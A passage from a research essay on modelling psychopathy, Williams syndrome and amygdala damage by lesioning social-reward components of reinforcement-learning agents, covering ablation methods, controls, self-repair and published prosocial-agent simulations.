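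Some of these fears may be reasonable. About 95 per cent of people with the syndrome have hyperacusis, a sensitivity to sound that can make loud noises painful, and many have spent a lot of time in hospital. An experimenter could imitate the hyperacusis by making noise more unpleasant in the agent's reward function and letting the agent learn to fear whatever predicts noise. But that would be a second change, and any fears it produced would not be evidence for the model of the social circuit. Royston and colleagues think noise phobias are unlikely to fully account for the high rate of phobias.

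### Four explanations

Dichter, Damiano and Allen (2012), in *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, describe three competing models of the friendliness seen in Williams syndrome: a stronger drive to interact, stronger emotional responsiveness and a lack of social fear. A fourth explanation is that the frontal lobes fail to restrain a normal wish to approach people. Hirai, Muramatsu and colleagues (2017), in *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces*, contrast this frontal account with one based on the amygdala. The changes and predictions in the table come from these four explanations.

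| Explanation | Change to the agent | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger drive to interact | Add a reward for company | Works harder than normal to reach people, even when there is nothing to fear |
| Stronger emotional responsiveness | Increase the effect of others' feelings on reward | Seeks out happy people, but finds unhappy ones more upsetting |
| No social fear | Block learned fear of people and leave other fears alone | Stops avoiding threatening people, but works no harder to reach safe ones |
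| Weak frontal inhibition | Weaken the mechanism that stops an action | Approaches people it has judged to be risky, and also acts rashly when nobody is there |

An agent might approach strangers because its social drive is stronger or because it lacks fear, and watching it approach would not show which. Suppose an agent approaches when its drive D exceeds its fear F. A stranger normally produces D = 2 and F = 3, so the agent stays away. Either raising D to 4 or lowering F to 1 makes it approach. If the stranger is safely behind glass, F drops to 0 in both altered agents, and only the one with the stronger drive should work unusually hard to get closer.

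Face ratings have not settled the matter in people, because two studies described by Plesa Skwerer (2009) disagree. Bellugi and colleagues found in 1999 that people with Williams syndrome rated faces too positively, much as patients with amygdala damage do. Frigerio and colleagues found in 2006 that people with the syndrome gave unusually high ratings only to happy faces, and concluded that the problem was weak inhibition. That conclusion is doubtful, because stronger emotional responsiveness would also raise ratings of happy faces, and rating a photograph gives a person little to inhibit.

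Hirai and colleagues cite an imaging study that gives better evidence for the frontal account. People with the syndrome had less activity than controls in parts of the frontal lobes during a task that sometimes required them to withhold a response. But a general problem with inhibition would not by itself explain why people with the syndrome are so interested in others.

### An amygdala that responds differently to faces and scenes

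In *Neural correlates of genetically abnormal social cognition in Williams syndrome*, Meyer-Lindenberg, Hariri and Munoz (2005) found that people with Williams syndrome had less amygdala activity than controls when they saw threatening faces, but more when they saw threatening scenes. In 2009, Haas's group found an unusually strong amygdala response to happy faces. Lowering the responsiveness of the whole amygdala in Blair's model would not reproduce this pattern, because it would weaken every response. The model would need separate settings for threatening faces, happy faces and scenes.

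The weak response to threatening faces fits an absence of social fear, but it may result from the friendliness rather than cause it. Jennifer Blackford and colleagues compared people with Williams syndrome with a group high in non-social fear and a highly sociable group. Vanderbilt University (2011) reports that the Williams group's response to frightening social images was in proportion to their sociability, while their response to non-social images such as spiders was larger than the fearful group's. The stronger response to non-social threats therefore looks more specific to the syndrome than the weaker response to faces.

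Hirai and colleagues tested whether people with Williams syndrome still notice fear in faces. Thirteen participants with the syndrome searched for a fearful face among neutral ones, or a neutral face among fearful ones. Like the two control groups, they found the fearful face faster than the neutral one. The researchers had expected this advantage to be smaller if an abnormal amygdala explained the friendliness seen in the syndrome.

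That is weaker evidence against the amygdala account than it seems. Hirai and colleagues point out that SM, who lost both amygdalae, also detects fearful faces normally, so the task may not depend on the amygdala. The result still gives modellers a reason not to remove the agent's ability to detect fear.

Studies of the amygdala's size are no clearer. *Amygdala and prefrontal cortex in Williams Syndrome hypersociability* calls the findings inconsistent. For example, in one of the two samples in Hoeft's study, the left amygdala was larger than in controls (1.80 millilitres against 1.60), and in the other it was smaller (1.85 against 2.10).

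Lew, Groeniger and colleagues (2020), in *Serotonergic innervation of the amygdala is increased in autism spectrum disorder*, examined brains after death. They had previously found extra neurons in the lateral nucleus, where most information from the cortex enters the amygdala. In this study they measured the density of nerve fibres that carry serotonin, a chemical involved in anxiety and social behaviour. The average density was 21 to 46 per cent lower in Williams brains than in typical ones, depending on the part of the amygdala, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The study had only seven Williams brains, one of which the researchers excluded as an outlier. Williams brains did differ significantly from autistic brains in three of the four parts, but this doesn't show that their serotonin fibre density is abnormal.

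### Learning from a smile

Kleberg and colleagues tested whether social reward is stronger in Williams syndrome, using the kind of learning model an experimenter would build into an agent. Participants chose repeatedly between two balloons, one that won two-thirds of the time and one that won one-third of the time. In one round, a win produced an animation of a smiling woman, and in the other, a pile of gold coins.

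The 25 people with Williams syndrome chose the better balloon 63 per cent of the time when playing for smiles and 59 per cent when playing for coins. Neither the 24 people with other intellectual disabilities nor the 56 typically developing participants did significantly better with smiles than with coins.

The researchers used a learning rule of the same form as the one Gueguen and colleagues fitted to patients with ventromedial damage, but let the value of an outcome vary from person to person. A win counts as 1 − d and a loss as −d, where d is the weight a person gives to losses. Lowering d from 0.7 to 0.6 therefore raises the value of a win from 0.3 to 0.4 and that of a loss from −0.7 to −0.6. Smiles lowered d in the Williams group but did not significantly change the learning rate, which suggests that smiles made winning matter more without making people learn faster from each result.

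The experiment supports an increase in social reward, but it does not show which kind. A smile provides both company and a sign that somebody is pleased, so it could satisfy either a drive to interact or a drive to please. Losses always produced a letter X, never a frown, so the study also does not show whether disapproval has an unusually strong effect. An experimenter could give an agent smiles, neutral faces and frowns as feedback.

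The study does little to explain the anxiety. The Williams group weighted losses heavily, which Kleberg and colleagues speculate could be a risk factor for anxiety disorders. But the group with other intellectual disabilities weighted them similarly, and within the Williams group the weight on losses was not significantly related to the severity of anxiety.

### Missing genes in people and mice

About 2 per cent of people with Williams syndrome have a smaller deletion than usual, which helps researchers work out what each gene contributes. Hoeft and colleagues studied eight such people and reported approachability scores of 21, 26 and 28 for three adults, compared with an average of 17.6 for people with the usual deletion. Two of the three had both copies of GTF2I, a gene that other researchers have linked to sociability, so losing a copy does not seem necessary for high approachability.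 Hoeft and colleagues suggest LIMK1 as a candidate instead, because all eight people had lost a copy of it.

The evidence is thin. Six of the eight people belonged to one family, and all eight had already been clinically diagnosed with Williams syndrome, so the study could have missed people with similar deletions and ordinary sociability. Low intelligence is an unlikely explanation for the high ratings, though, because the three adults had IQs of 88, 79 and 84, compared with an average of 69 in the main Williams group.

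Mouse studies support a role for GTF2I and its neighbour GTF2IRD1. Kleberg and colleagues cite work by Barak and colleagues (2019), who deleted the mouse version of GTF2I from neurons. The deletion altered the animals' behaviour and their myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, and a drug that restores myelin could reverse the changes. If poor insulation contributes to the human syndrome, the fault may be in the connections between brain regions. An experimenter could model such a fault by adding delay or noise to the signals between two modules while leaving the modules intact.

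Hoeft and colleagues describe mice with disrupted copies of the GTF2IRD1 gene that were more social and less aggressive, but also less fearful and anxious. People with Williams syndrome are more anxious than average, so their friendliness and anxiety may have different genetic causes. The comparison is uncertain because people with the syndrome are missing only one copy of each affected gene, and some effects seen in mice with no working copy do not appear in mice with one.

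Oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, might contribute to both the friendliness and the trouble with friendships. Järvinen and Bellugi describe a study in which people with Williams syndrome had higher oxytocin levels than controls. Within the Williams group, higher levels were associated with more approach and poorer adaptive social behaviour, though these correlations cannot show that oxytocin causes either. Haas and Smith note that no gene known to make oxytocin or carry its signal lies in the deleted region, so the deletion would have to affect oxytocin indirectly.

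### Changing Byrnes's circuit

Byrnes has not used his circuit to explain Williams syndrome, so the changes in this part are derivations. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* leaves many social instincts for later and does not specify a separate drive to interact with people. An experimenter could add one by including a reward for company, b, in the formula:

R_social = g · (b + a · f · p)

The other terms are the gate (g), the observer's arousal, the friend/enemy parameter (f) and the other person's apparent pleasure (p). Suppose a stranger opens the gate (g = 1) and produces arousal of 1, and f is 0.5. Without the company reward (b), a pleased stranger with p = 0.8 is worth 0.4 and a displeased one with p = −0.8 is worth −0.4. Setting b to 0.5 raises these values to 0.9 and 0.1, so the agent has a reason to approach both.

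The experimenter could instead leave b at zero and have the agent treat every stranger as a close friend. With f at 0.9, the pleased stranger is worth 0.72 and the displeased one −0.72, so the agent should seek out cheerful strangers but find unhappy ones more upsetting than before. The disagreement between Bellugi and Frigerio bears on which model to choose, because high ratings for all faces would favour the company reward, whereas high ratings for happy faces alone would favour the change to f. *Sensitivity of the Autonomic Nervous System to Visual and Auditory Affect* lists increased empathy as part of the syndrome. This also favours f, because a reward for company doesn't make the agent respond more strongly to other people's feelings.

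A third possibility is raising arousal, a, but the evidence is mixed. Järvinen and Bellugi report that people with Williams syndrome often have low arousal at rest, but this matters little here because a stands for the brief jump on recognising someone. Live faces produce the usual rise in skin conductance, a measure of sweating. One study found signs of a stronger heart response, while another found that the pupils widened less than normal at negative expressions. If a were lower only when the other person was displeased, approval would reward the agent at full strength and disapproval would barely affect it. That could make it approach people whom a normal agent would avoid.

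Järvinen and Bellugi also describe a study in which the skin's response to faces did not fade with repetition as it normally does. An experimenter could imitate this by preventing *a* from declining over repeated encounters, which might also make the agent look at faces for longer.

None of these changes would make an agent afraid of thunder, because they all act through the gate, which is closed when the agent is neither perceiving nor thinking about another individual. To reproduce the anxiety as well, the experimenter would have to change how the agent responds to non-social threats, or find a shared mechanism that affects social and non-social fear in opposite directions. Two separate changes are plausible in a condition caused by the deletion of more than 20 genes, but each extra change makes a match easier to obtain and therefore weaker evidence for the circuit proposal.

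### Checking the friendships

The changes to b and f could both weaken friendships. An agent that receives the same reward for anyone's company has less reason to stay with a particular companion. If every stranger starts with f at 0.9 and the maximum is 1, good experiences can make a friend only slightly more valuable than a stranger. These agents would lose friends by wandering off. Järvinen and Bellugi instead describe people who lack the skills to maintain a friendship, which suggests their companions may leave them. An experimenter should therefore record who ends each relationship.

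Intellectual disability could also explain the trouble making friends, so a fair test needs four agents: one normal, one with a reduced capacity to learn, one with only the social change, and one with both changes. All four should have their settings from the start of development, because the deletion is present from then. If the agent with only the social change makes friends normally and the one with both changes does not, the social change alone cannot explain the problem. If the agent with only reduced capacity has as much trouble as the one with both changes, the social change may not contribute. People with other intellectual disabilities provide a human comparison for the agent with only reduced capacity, and the three adults with partial deletions come closest to the one with only the social change.

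## Choosing the damage: which part, how much, and before or after learning

To imitate psychopathy, Williams syndrome or amygdala damage, an experimenter has to choose which part of the agent to damage, how, and when. Any of these choices can change the result, so the experimenter should make them before seeing how the damaged agent behaves.

### Six kinds of damage

Suppose a part normally outputs x, and damage changes this to x′. The last column of the table applies each kind of damage to p, the signal in Byrnes's circuit for how pleased another person seems. The effects follow from the formula R_social = g · a · f · p, though Byrnes has not derived them.

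| Damage | Formula | Effect if applied to p |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | x′ = 0 | All four social rewards vanish |
| Scale down | x′ = kx, with k between 0 and 1 | All four weaken in proportion |
| Flip the sign | x′ = −x | A friend's pain becomes rewarding and an enemy's pain unpleasant |
| Add noise | x′ = x + ε, where ε is random and averages 0 | Rewards are right on average, but the agent learns from them more slowly |
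| Delay | x′(t) = x(t − d) | The agent credits the wrong action with cheering up a friend |
| Replace with the average | x′ = x̄ | A friend's company brings the same reward whatever the friend feels |

Replacing p with its average removes sympathy but can also add a small reward for company, which is one of the proposed models of Williams syndrome. If companions are usually mildly content, the average might be 0.2, and meeting a friend with f = 0.5 and a = 1 would always bring a reward of 0.1. Deletion avoids this, because a p of 0 means that the other person seems neither pleased nor displeased.

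Zero rarely has such a clear meaning inside a learned network. Suppose a unit's activity is 6 when a companion is content and 2 when the companion is distressed. If the experimenter sets the unit to 0, every companion will seem more distressed than any the agent met in training, and the rest of the network has never learned how to respond to that value. Setting the unit to 4, halfway between 2 and 6, comes much closer to removing the information.

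AI researchers call disabling part of a network "ablation". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure its strength with the formula

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the value the experimenter gives the unit, m is the midpoint between its activity in the present and opposite cases, and Δ is the opposite activity minus the present one. A λ of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the distinction between the cases, and −1 reverses it. For the contented companion, m is 4 and Δ is −4, so setting the unit to 0 gives a λ of −2, more than a full reversal.

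Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value does harm. It deletes information the network needs, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To minimise spoofing, they search for the constant that keeps the network's output closest to normal. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences the model had to complete with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11 per cent as much harm as zero and 33 per cent as much as the component's average value. Spoofing therefore accounted for most of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing.

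Values that are normal for each unit can still be abnormal in combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple proof. Suppose the joint activity of two units always stays within a circle of radius r. If an experimenter takes the first unit's value from the state (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r), the result is (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41r from its centre. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network, but it can activate pathways that the intact network never uses.

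*Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* notes that adding or removing activity may also force a real brain into a state that does not occur naturally. An unnatural state can therefore be acceptable in a simulated injury, but it should result from losing the part rather than from an arbitrary replacement value. An experimenter who sets a learned unit to zero should repeat the test with the unit set to its average, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did for its main experiments.

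### Removing a reward before or after learning

In this example, an agent can help a companion or ignore it. By helping, it loses 0.2 units of reward from missed feeding time but gains 0.8 from social reward, so it learns that helping is worth 0.6. Ignoring the companion is worth 0. Each time the agent helps, it uses the reward r to update Q, its estimate of what helping is worth, by the rule that Gueguen and colleagues fitted to their patients' choices, Q′ = Q + α(r − Q), with a learning rate α of 0.1.

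If the experimenter freezes learning and then removes the social reward, the agent keeps helping indefinitely. It chooses by comparing Q with 0, and Q stays at 0.6 because a change in reward can alter Q only through learning. This is a useful check on the software, because any change in behaviour would mean the edit had damaged something besides the reward.

The check works only for parts that act purely through reward. The gate in Byrnes's circuit also directs the agent's attention towards other people, so damaging it changes what the agent perceives, even if the agent is frozen. An agent that uses its reward function while planning would also change as soon as the damage was done.

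If learning continues, each act of helping now brings −0.2, and after n acts the estimate is

Q = −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ

This falls below zero after the 14th act, and the agent stops helping unless it sometimes tries actions at random. An experimenter who tested the agent only right after the damage would conclude that the social reward had no effect on helping.

If the social reward is missing from the start, Q begins at 0 and drops below 0 the first time the agent helps, so the agent never forms the habit. In this toy example, the two damaged agents end up almost identical. In a larger network they should differ, because the agent that once had the reward also learned to notice when a companion is in trouble and how to help. The other agent had little reason to learn these skills.

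Restoring the reward could reveal this leftover knowledge, but slow recovery would not prove that the knowledge was gone. *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (2026) describes an agent that kept learning to play a card game as the rules changed. When one card became weaker, the agent quickly stopped choosing it. After the card's original rule returned, the agent did not choose it for about 200 million decisions, and took 400 to 500 million to regain about half its former preference. Because it no longer chose the card, it began to learn that the card had improved only when the game put copies in its hand. An agent that has stopped helping could be stuck in the same way, so the experimenter should make it help a few times after restoring the reward.

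How long the agent trained before the damage may matter too. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) contains a design for testing this. For between 100 and 2,000 trials, a simulated agent chose between pressing a lever, which paid 1 unit half the time, and leisure, which always paid 0.1. In one version, the lever then paid nothing for 750 trials while leisure still paid 0.1, and the researchers measured how often the agent pressed the lever at the end. Replacing the lever with helping would show whether long-established helping continues after its reward stops.

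### Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's simulations

In *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002) applied the same damage to networks either before or after training. The networks learned from examples, not from reward, to form past tenses in an artificial language modelled on English. Each network learned 410 regular verbs, like "talk" and "talked", and 90 exceptions, like "hide" and "hid". Undamaged networks scored 100 per cent on regular verbs and on exceptions like "hid", and applied the regular rule correctly to 77 per cent of new verbs.

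| Damage | After training | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Remove connections | Losing 2.5% of them lowers the score on regular verbs to about 90% | It takes a loss of 80% to lower the score as much |
| Add noise to unit activity | The networks keep some ability even at a standard deviation of 0.7 | A standard deviation of 0.2 prevents all learning |
| Make units respond more sharply to small changes in input | Exceptions fall from 100% to 30%, while regular verbs barely suffer | Little effect |

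Losing connections does more damage after training than before, because a trained network already stores verbs in those connections, while an untrained network can store them in whatever connections remain. Noise does more damage before training, because the network never receives a clear example to learn from, whereas a trained network can tolerate noise.

The pattern of errors differed even when the overall damage was similar. With noise present from the start, the network got 90 per cent of regular verbs and 69 per cent of exceptions right. With stronger noise added after training, it got 87 per cent of regular verbs and 79 per cent of exceptions right. An experimenter who modelled a developmental condition by damaging a trained network would have underestimated how selective the deficit was.

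Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith mainly challenged the assumption that when one part of the mind fails to develop, the rest still develops normally, which they call Residual Normality. They tested it in a network with two routes from input to output. In normal development, one route came to handle more of the regular verbs and the other more of the exceptions. When they damaged one route before training, the other handled some of the verbs that the damaged route would normally have handled, and did worse on its usual ones. Residual Normality held in a version where they assigned regular verbs to one route and exceptions to the other in advance.

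Byrnes's circuit would fall between these two versions. The programmer writes the innate drives by hand, so damage to one leaves the code for others, such as hunger or pain, unchanged, but it can still change what the agent learns. A social agent also chooses its own company, unlike a network that receives the same verbs whatever its damage. An agent with early damage may avoid others and so learn less about them. To separate the effect of this lost experience from the direct effect of the damage, an experimenter could train a second damaged agent on a recording of an intact agent's experiences.

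*How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003) disputes the argument about children. It contends that no developmental disorder has been shown to produce a fundamentally different mental architecture, and that the evidence supports Residual Normality. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith had already argued that researchers often stop looking once a test score is normal. In the face recognition study they cite, people with Williams syndrome scored in the normal range but did better with faces they could identify from a single feature than with those that depended on the arrangement of features. Control participants showed no such difference. In a simulated agent, the experimenter can check directly for hidden differences like this by damaging each surviving part in turn and seeing whether it does the same job as in an intact agent.

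### Matching the damage to the condition

Researchers have measured callous traits in boys as young as nine, so an agent meant to model psychopathy should be damaged before it starts learning. Because the loss of empathy in psychopathy is modest, the experimenter should lower arousal or raise the gate's threshold instead of deleting arousal or the gate. To choose the amount, the experimenter could train groups of agents at several settings and pick the one that lowers their concern for others by 0.40 standard deviations, the average deficit in affective empathy. If the experimenter keeps that setting for every other test, the results of those tests are real predictions.

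An agent meant to model Williams syndrome should also have its changes from the start of learning. An experimenter who adds noise between modules to imitate poorly insulated nerve fibres should use far less of it in a developing agent than in a trained one, judging by Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's results.

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith also modelled how people with Williams syndrome form past tenses. Their network reproduced the pattern when they changed how it represented the sounds of words or added noise to its information about word meanings, but not when they only slowed its learning. Slow learning may therefore be a poor substitute for other ways of reducing an agent's capacity, so the experimenter should try several.

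To simulate amygdala damage, the experimenter would remove something the agent has learned. In Byrnes's account, the most likely target is the predictor that raises arousal in response to sights and sounds. Urbach-Wiethe disease can destroy the amygdala gradually, so the experimenter could multiply the predictor's output by a number that falls slowly from 1 to 0 while the rest of the agent keeps learning. Deleting the predictor in one step would be closer to a sudden injury.

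An argument in *Social drives 1* suggests that without the predictor, merely suspecting that a spider is nearby would no longer feel unpleasant. The agent should stay cautious for a while, because hidden spiders resemble visible ones, and then learn the difference and become careless about threats it cannot see. Innate detectors should still make it react to threats it can see. SM calmly held a snake, which does not fit that last prediction well.

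### Controls

In animal research, a sham lesion is an operation that includes every step except the damage. The equivalent for an agent is to save it, reload it with its settings unchanged and give it as much further training as the damaged agent gets. Any change in the sham agent's behaviour comes from the extra training or the procedure.

A second control is to damage something unrelated by the same amount. If halving social reward lowers the agent's reward by an average of 0.1 units per step, the experimenter could subtract 0.1 units per step from the reward for exploring. Matching the damage is harder for learned parts. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) disabled three attention heads, which are components that move information between words, in GPT-2-small. For comparison, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the original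 set in harm to the task, change in the model's output and depth in the network.

Testing several doses shows whether the effect changes with dose as the proposed circuit implies. If arousal simply multiplies social reward, halving arousal should halve the reward for every encounter, but not if there is a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the effects of components at three doses, then used the lines to predict the effects at two held-out doses. The median error was 9 per cent of the response range.

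The experimenter also needs many agents with different random seeds, the numbers that determine an agent's starting connections and the chance events in its training. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averaged each result over 30 seeds. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith trained six networks and, for some kinds of damage, damaged each one ten times, which gave 60 results from only six independently trained networks. An experimenter would need about 100 agents in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. Fewer would be enough if each damaged agent were compared with an intact agent that had the same seed and the two behaved similarly.

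Finally, tests of general competence should show that the intact agent has learned something and that the damaged one can still do ordinary things, such as feed itself and find its way around. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, ran the first check on a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play, 175 when they fed the network noise instead of the game and 129 when they shuffled its connections. The network had therefore learned something about the game, but it scored well below the average human player's 1,652.

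### When surviving parts compensate

Damaging one part of a model may have little effect because other parts make up for it, which language model researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer made another increase its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair as the difference between the expected and actual drop in the correct word's score. If an attention head contributes 0.5 to that score, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The paper found that self-repair was usually incomplete, varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes left the model better than before.

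Gong and colleagues' work on GPT-2-small shows that disabling one part of a model can give a misleading picture of its importance. Given a sentence in which John hands Mary a drink, the model prefers "Mary" to "John" as the recipient by an average margin of 2.57. Disabling the three heads that mainly supply the name lowers the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Disabling both groups together does 1.9 times as much harm as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues found the backups by looking for heads that became more important after the first three were disabled. This method scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.40 when they first disabled matched sets of other heads instead.

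Backups may already be active before any damage, and may compensate for it without detecting or reacting to it. Ahmad and colleagues studied four other language models as they judged whether statements were true. Of 81 parts that the main signal could influence, 52 opposed it in proportion to its strength and 16 reinforced it. When the researchers weakened the signal, the opposition weakened too, so the judgement suffered less than expected. Seven of the ten GPT-2-small heads that they could test behaved the same way.

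This self-repair happens without any learning. An agent that keeps learning can also compensate by finding new ways to produce the same behavior. To separate the two effects, the experimenter could test the damaged agent with learning frozen, then let it learn and test it again. The evidence on self-repair comes from language models, and agents trained by reinforcement learning may show more or less of it.

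### Damaging several parts at once

Compensation means that damaging one part at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent scores 10 for helping, 9 without sympathy reward, 9 without approval reward and 0 without either. Each lesion on its own costs one point, so neither reward looks important. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team, avoids this mistake. For a part i, it is

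φᵢ = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where v is the agent's score and S is the set of parts already in place when i joins. The average covers every order in which the parts could join. Sympathy adds 9 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is 5, and so is the value of approval.

Fakhar and Hilgetag used Shapley values to rank the units in their Space Invaders network and got a different ranking from the one single lesions gave. The highest-ranked unit represented doing nothing, and removing it did almost no harm. One of the network's inputs tended to activate this unit, while a connection from the unit back to itself inhibited it. Cutting only that self-connection did more harm than any other single cut, because the agent kept choosing to do nothing. Cutting the input as well restored normal play. A similar arrangement may explain why partial amygdala damage can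 increase fear while more complete damage reduces it.

The number of combinations doubles with each extra part. Byrnes's circuit has about seven parts to damage, which makes 2⁷, or 128, combinations. If the damage comes after learning and the experimenter freezes the agent, each combination requires only another round of tests. Damage before learning requires training a separate group of agents for each combination, which comes to 3,840 agents with 30 seeds per combination. Fakhar and Hilgetag had too many combinations to test, so they estimated the values from 1,000 random orders.

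Shapley values would still not distinguish the four terms of Byrnes's formula if the experimenter measured only social reward. The terms are multiplied together, so deleting any one eliminates the reward, and each gets a quarter of the credit. Scaling has the same problem, because halving any term halves the reward. Replacing a term with its average does distinguish three of the four. With f fixed at its average, an agent treats friends and enemies alike. With a fixed, it takes a neighbour's displeasure as seriously as a boss's, and with p fixed, it responds the same way whatever others feel.

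## What published simulations have done and found

Several published models come close to simulating a lesion of a social drive, though few are described that way. Some switch off an agent's concern for its partner and change nothing else, but the results were not compared with patients. Others are meant to simulate psychopathy or Williams syndrome, but they change many settings at once or use settings chosen to produce the intended behaviour.

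### Two agents and one supply of food

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) reports the cleanest experiment, adapted from a study of capuchin monkeys that shared food through a mesh. In the simplest version, each of two agents has an energy level that is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low, and it stays low until the agent gets food. Only one agent, the possessor, can act. It can eat the food, which makes its own energy high, or pass it, which makes its partner's energy high. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

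The possessor learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward comes from moving closer to a healthy internal state:

r = β(D_before − D_after)

D, the drive, measures how far the agent is from that state, and β is a constant. A follow-up paper, Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gives the preferences behind D, from which it works out at about 0.05 with high energy and 3.0 with low energy. If β is 1, eating when hungry therefore earns about 2.9. To make the possessor care about its partner, the researchers add part of the partner's drive to its own:

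D = D_possessor + w · D_partner

The coupling weight w was set to 0.5, so feeding a hungry partner was worth about half as much as feeding oneself. Four versions of the possessor were trained, with 20 runs of each.

| Version | Sees the partner's energy | Coupled to the partner's energy | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Much the same, so episodes stay short |
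| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food often, whether or not the partner needs it |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food more selectively, when the partner is hungry |

If we treat the full version as the healthy agent, the cognitive and affective versions each have one lesion. The cognitive version lacks the coupling, and its possessor sees that its partner is hungry but keeps eating. The affective version lacks the view of the partner's energy, and its possessor still helps but wastes a lot of food. Yoshida and Man trained each version from scratch rather than damaging an agent that had already learned to share, so these lesions represent damage before learning.

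There are two reasons to be cautious about the cognitive version's resemblance to the textbook psychopath, who knows but does not care. First, Yoshida and Man show by analysing the task that eating is always the best choice for a possessor that values only its own energy, so the reward function guaranteed the result. Second, they gave the possessor its partner's energy level as an input but did not test whether it retained that information, and a network may learn to ignore an input that does not increase its reward. To show that cognitive empathy survived, an experimenter would have to test whether the agent can report its partner's energy level, for example by briefly rewarding correct answers.

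The affective version is more informative, because it was less obvious that an agent unable to sense its partner's hunger would compensate by overfeeding the partner.

The task is also too simple to reproduce a partial loss of concern. Suppose the partner is hungry and the possessor is not. Passing the food is worth 2.9w to the possessor but leaves it with a 10 per cent chance of going hungry, an expected loss of 0.29. The possessor therefore benefits from passing if w is above 0.1. This rough estimate, which Yoshida and Man do not make, looks only one step ahead. But it suggests that reducing w from 0.5 to 0.2 would barely affect sharing, while reducing it to 0.05 would end it. Psychopathy involves a modest loss of affective empathy, so a better task would offer many chances to help, each requiring a different level of sacrifice.

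The researchers found that coupling was also needed in two harder environments. In the first, the partner is trapped at one end of a row of five squares and the food is at the other, so the possessor has to fetch the food and carry it across. In the second, both agents move around a field, and an agent that becomes too weak or has an accident cannot move until its partner feeds it. Neither uncoupled version learned to help in either environment.

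These results are encouraging after the failures in Pihlakas's benchmarks. Yoshida and Man's agents learned to look after themselves and a partner, so they could serve as the intact agents that a lesion study needs. In the field environment, however, both agents use the same network, so damaging it would damage both. An experimenter who wants to put one callous agent among normal companions would have to train them separately.

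### Damaging the ability to read a partner

In the 2024 experiments, the simulator gave the possessor its partner's true energy. In the 2025 paper, the possessor must infer it. Each agent displays an "expression", five numbers calculated from its energy by a fixed formula that is the same for both agents. The possessor uses a small network called a self-decoder to learn to calculate its own energy from its own expression, then applies the decoder to its partner's expression.

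Byrnes's circuit relies on a similar idea, except that its predictor reads concepts in the agent's mind, while this decoder reads an outward display.

Yoshida and Man then left the decoder at its random initial settings and compared how long both agents survived in the row of five squares. They reported the average number of steps over 20 runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Version | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
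|---|---|---|
| Sees the partner's expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Coupled, does not see the expression | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Sees the expression and is coupled | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |

The first row roughly matches what total neglect would produce. An agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step and the episode ends when its energy reaches −1, so a partner that started at 0 and never ate would last about 333 steps.

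In the last row, leaving the decoder untrained cuts survival by 57 per cent, but the pair still lives about three times as long as under neglect, which surprised the researchers. An untrained decoder gave no such benefit in the simpler food-sharing task. The researchers suggest the difference may arise because energy varies continuously in the row of squares.

A possible explanation is that a random decoder still responds to the partner's expression. If its output happens to move further from zero as the partner gets hungrier, the possessor has a reason to feed the partner, but if the output moves closer to zero, the possessor has a reason to let the partner starve. Some runs would then go well and others badly, which would fit the very wide confidence intervals. Yoshida and Man do not test this, but an experimenter could by fixing the decoder's output at its average.

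This experiment is the closest anyone has come to damaging the part of Byrnes's circuit that supplies *p*, the signal for how pleased another person seems. But it has no equivalent of the friend/enemy parameter, so it cannot show whether spite would disappear along with sympathy.

### Keeping the model of the partner, removing the concern

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) separated prediction from concern more carefully. Its agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0.

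The agents use active inference, an approach in which an agent chooses actions for the outcomes it prefers and for the information it expects to gain. Leaving the information aside, an agent values an action as

value = (1 − λ) · own payoff + λ · partner's payoff

where λ is its concern for the partner. If the agent expects the partner to cooperate with probability p, the payoffs give cooperation an advantage over defection of

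5λ − p − 1

When λ is 0, this is always negative, so defecting is better whatever the partner does. When λ is 0.6, it is always positive.

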